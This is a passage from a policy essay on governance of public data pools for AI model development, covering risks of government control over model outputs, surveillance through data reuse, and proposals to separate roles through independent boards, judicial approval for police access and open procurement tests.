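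The same power could serve a government that wants to control what models say or to learn more about its citizens. An operator that can refuse developers entry because of poor security can also refuse one whose chatbot embarrasses a minister. Democratic governments have already tried to use their position as customers to influence what models say. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies contract only with developers of language models that are "free from top-down ideological bias". The government decides what counts as bias, though some people will welcome the aim. Reports on who requests which data would help officials catch someone planning a biological weapon, but would also show them which journalists are studying police records.

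The main danger with private records is that they could be reused for a different purpose. Patients may accept a developer using their records to predict heart attacks but object to the police searching the same pool for a suspect. Hoffman reports that China's plan is partly meant to improve social credit and public security systems. A pool makes such reuse easier in any country, because someone has already matched and cleaned the records.

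The case for conditional access is strong for industrial and scientific data, which reveal little about people's opinions or private lives. Its strength for health records depends on who sets the conditions and who can access the records without meeting them. The case is weakest for political text and for rules on a model's answers, where a government has the most to gain from changing the conditions in its favour.

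### Which roles to separate

The most urgent step is to keep police and security services out of the pool unless a judge approves a specific request. Without this rule, better safeguards on developers would not protect patients from the state. The operator should log each request, and a body that can see secret material should check the log and publish yearly totals.

The government should also stay out of decisions about a model's views. When it pays universities or companies to build models, it could set conditions on provenance, security and opt-outs but leave the charter and the ratings to them. Switzerland comes close to this. South Korea could move towards it by having people outside the ministry choose the expert judges and by publishing their reasons. Teams would then have less reason to worry about offending officials before the next round.

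An independent board could run the pool under published admission rules, with members whom a minister cannot dismiss early. It would have to give reasons for each refusal, and a developer could appeal to a court. Regulators would need a budget that the sponsoring ministry does not control and the power to inspect a model before public services depend on it.

A ministry that wants to buy the model should first compare it with rivals in an open competition, with tests run by organisations that didn't pay for or build it. This would add months to a project and might end with the ministry buying a foreign product. That would be awkward for a government that funded its own model to depend less on foreign companies, but Parliament would at least know how good a model the money had bought.

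Separate offices offer little protection where one party appoints the people in all of them. China has different bodies for data policy, chatbots and policing, and all of them answer to the Communist Party. In a democracy, a new government could also replace a board or change the law. Publishing as much of the data and as many decisions as privacy allows gives some protection against this, because outsiders who downloaded an earlier version of a corpus can compare it with the next one and see what the new government removed.
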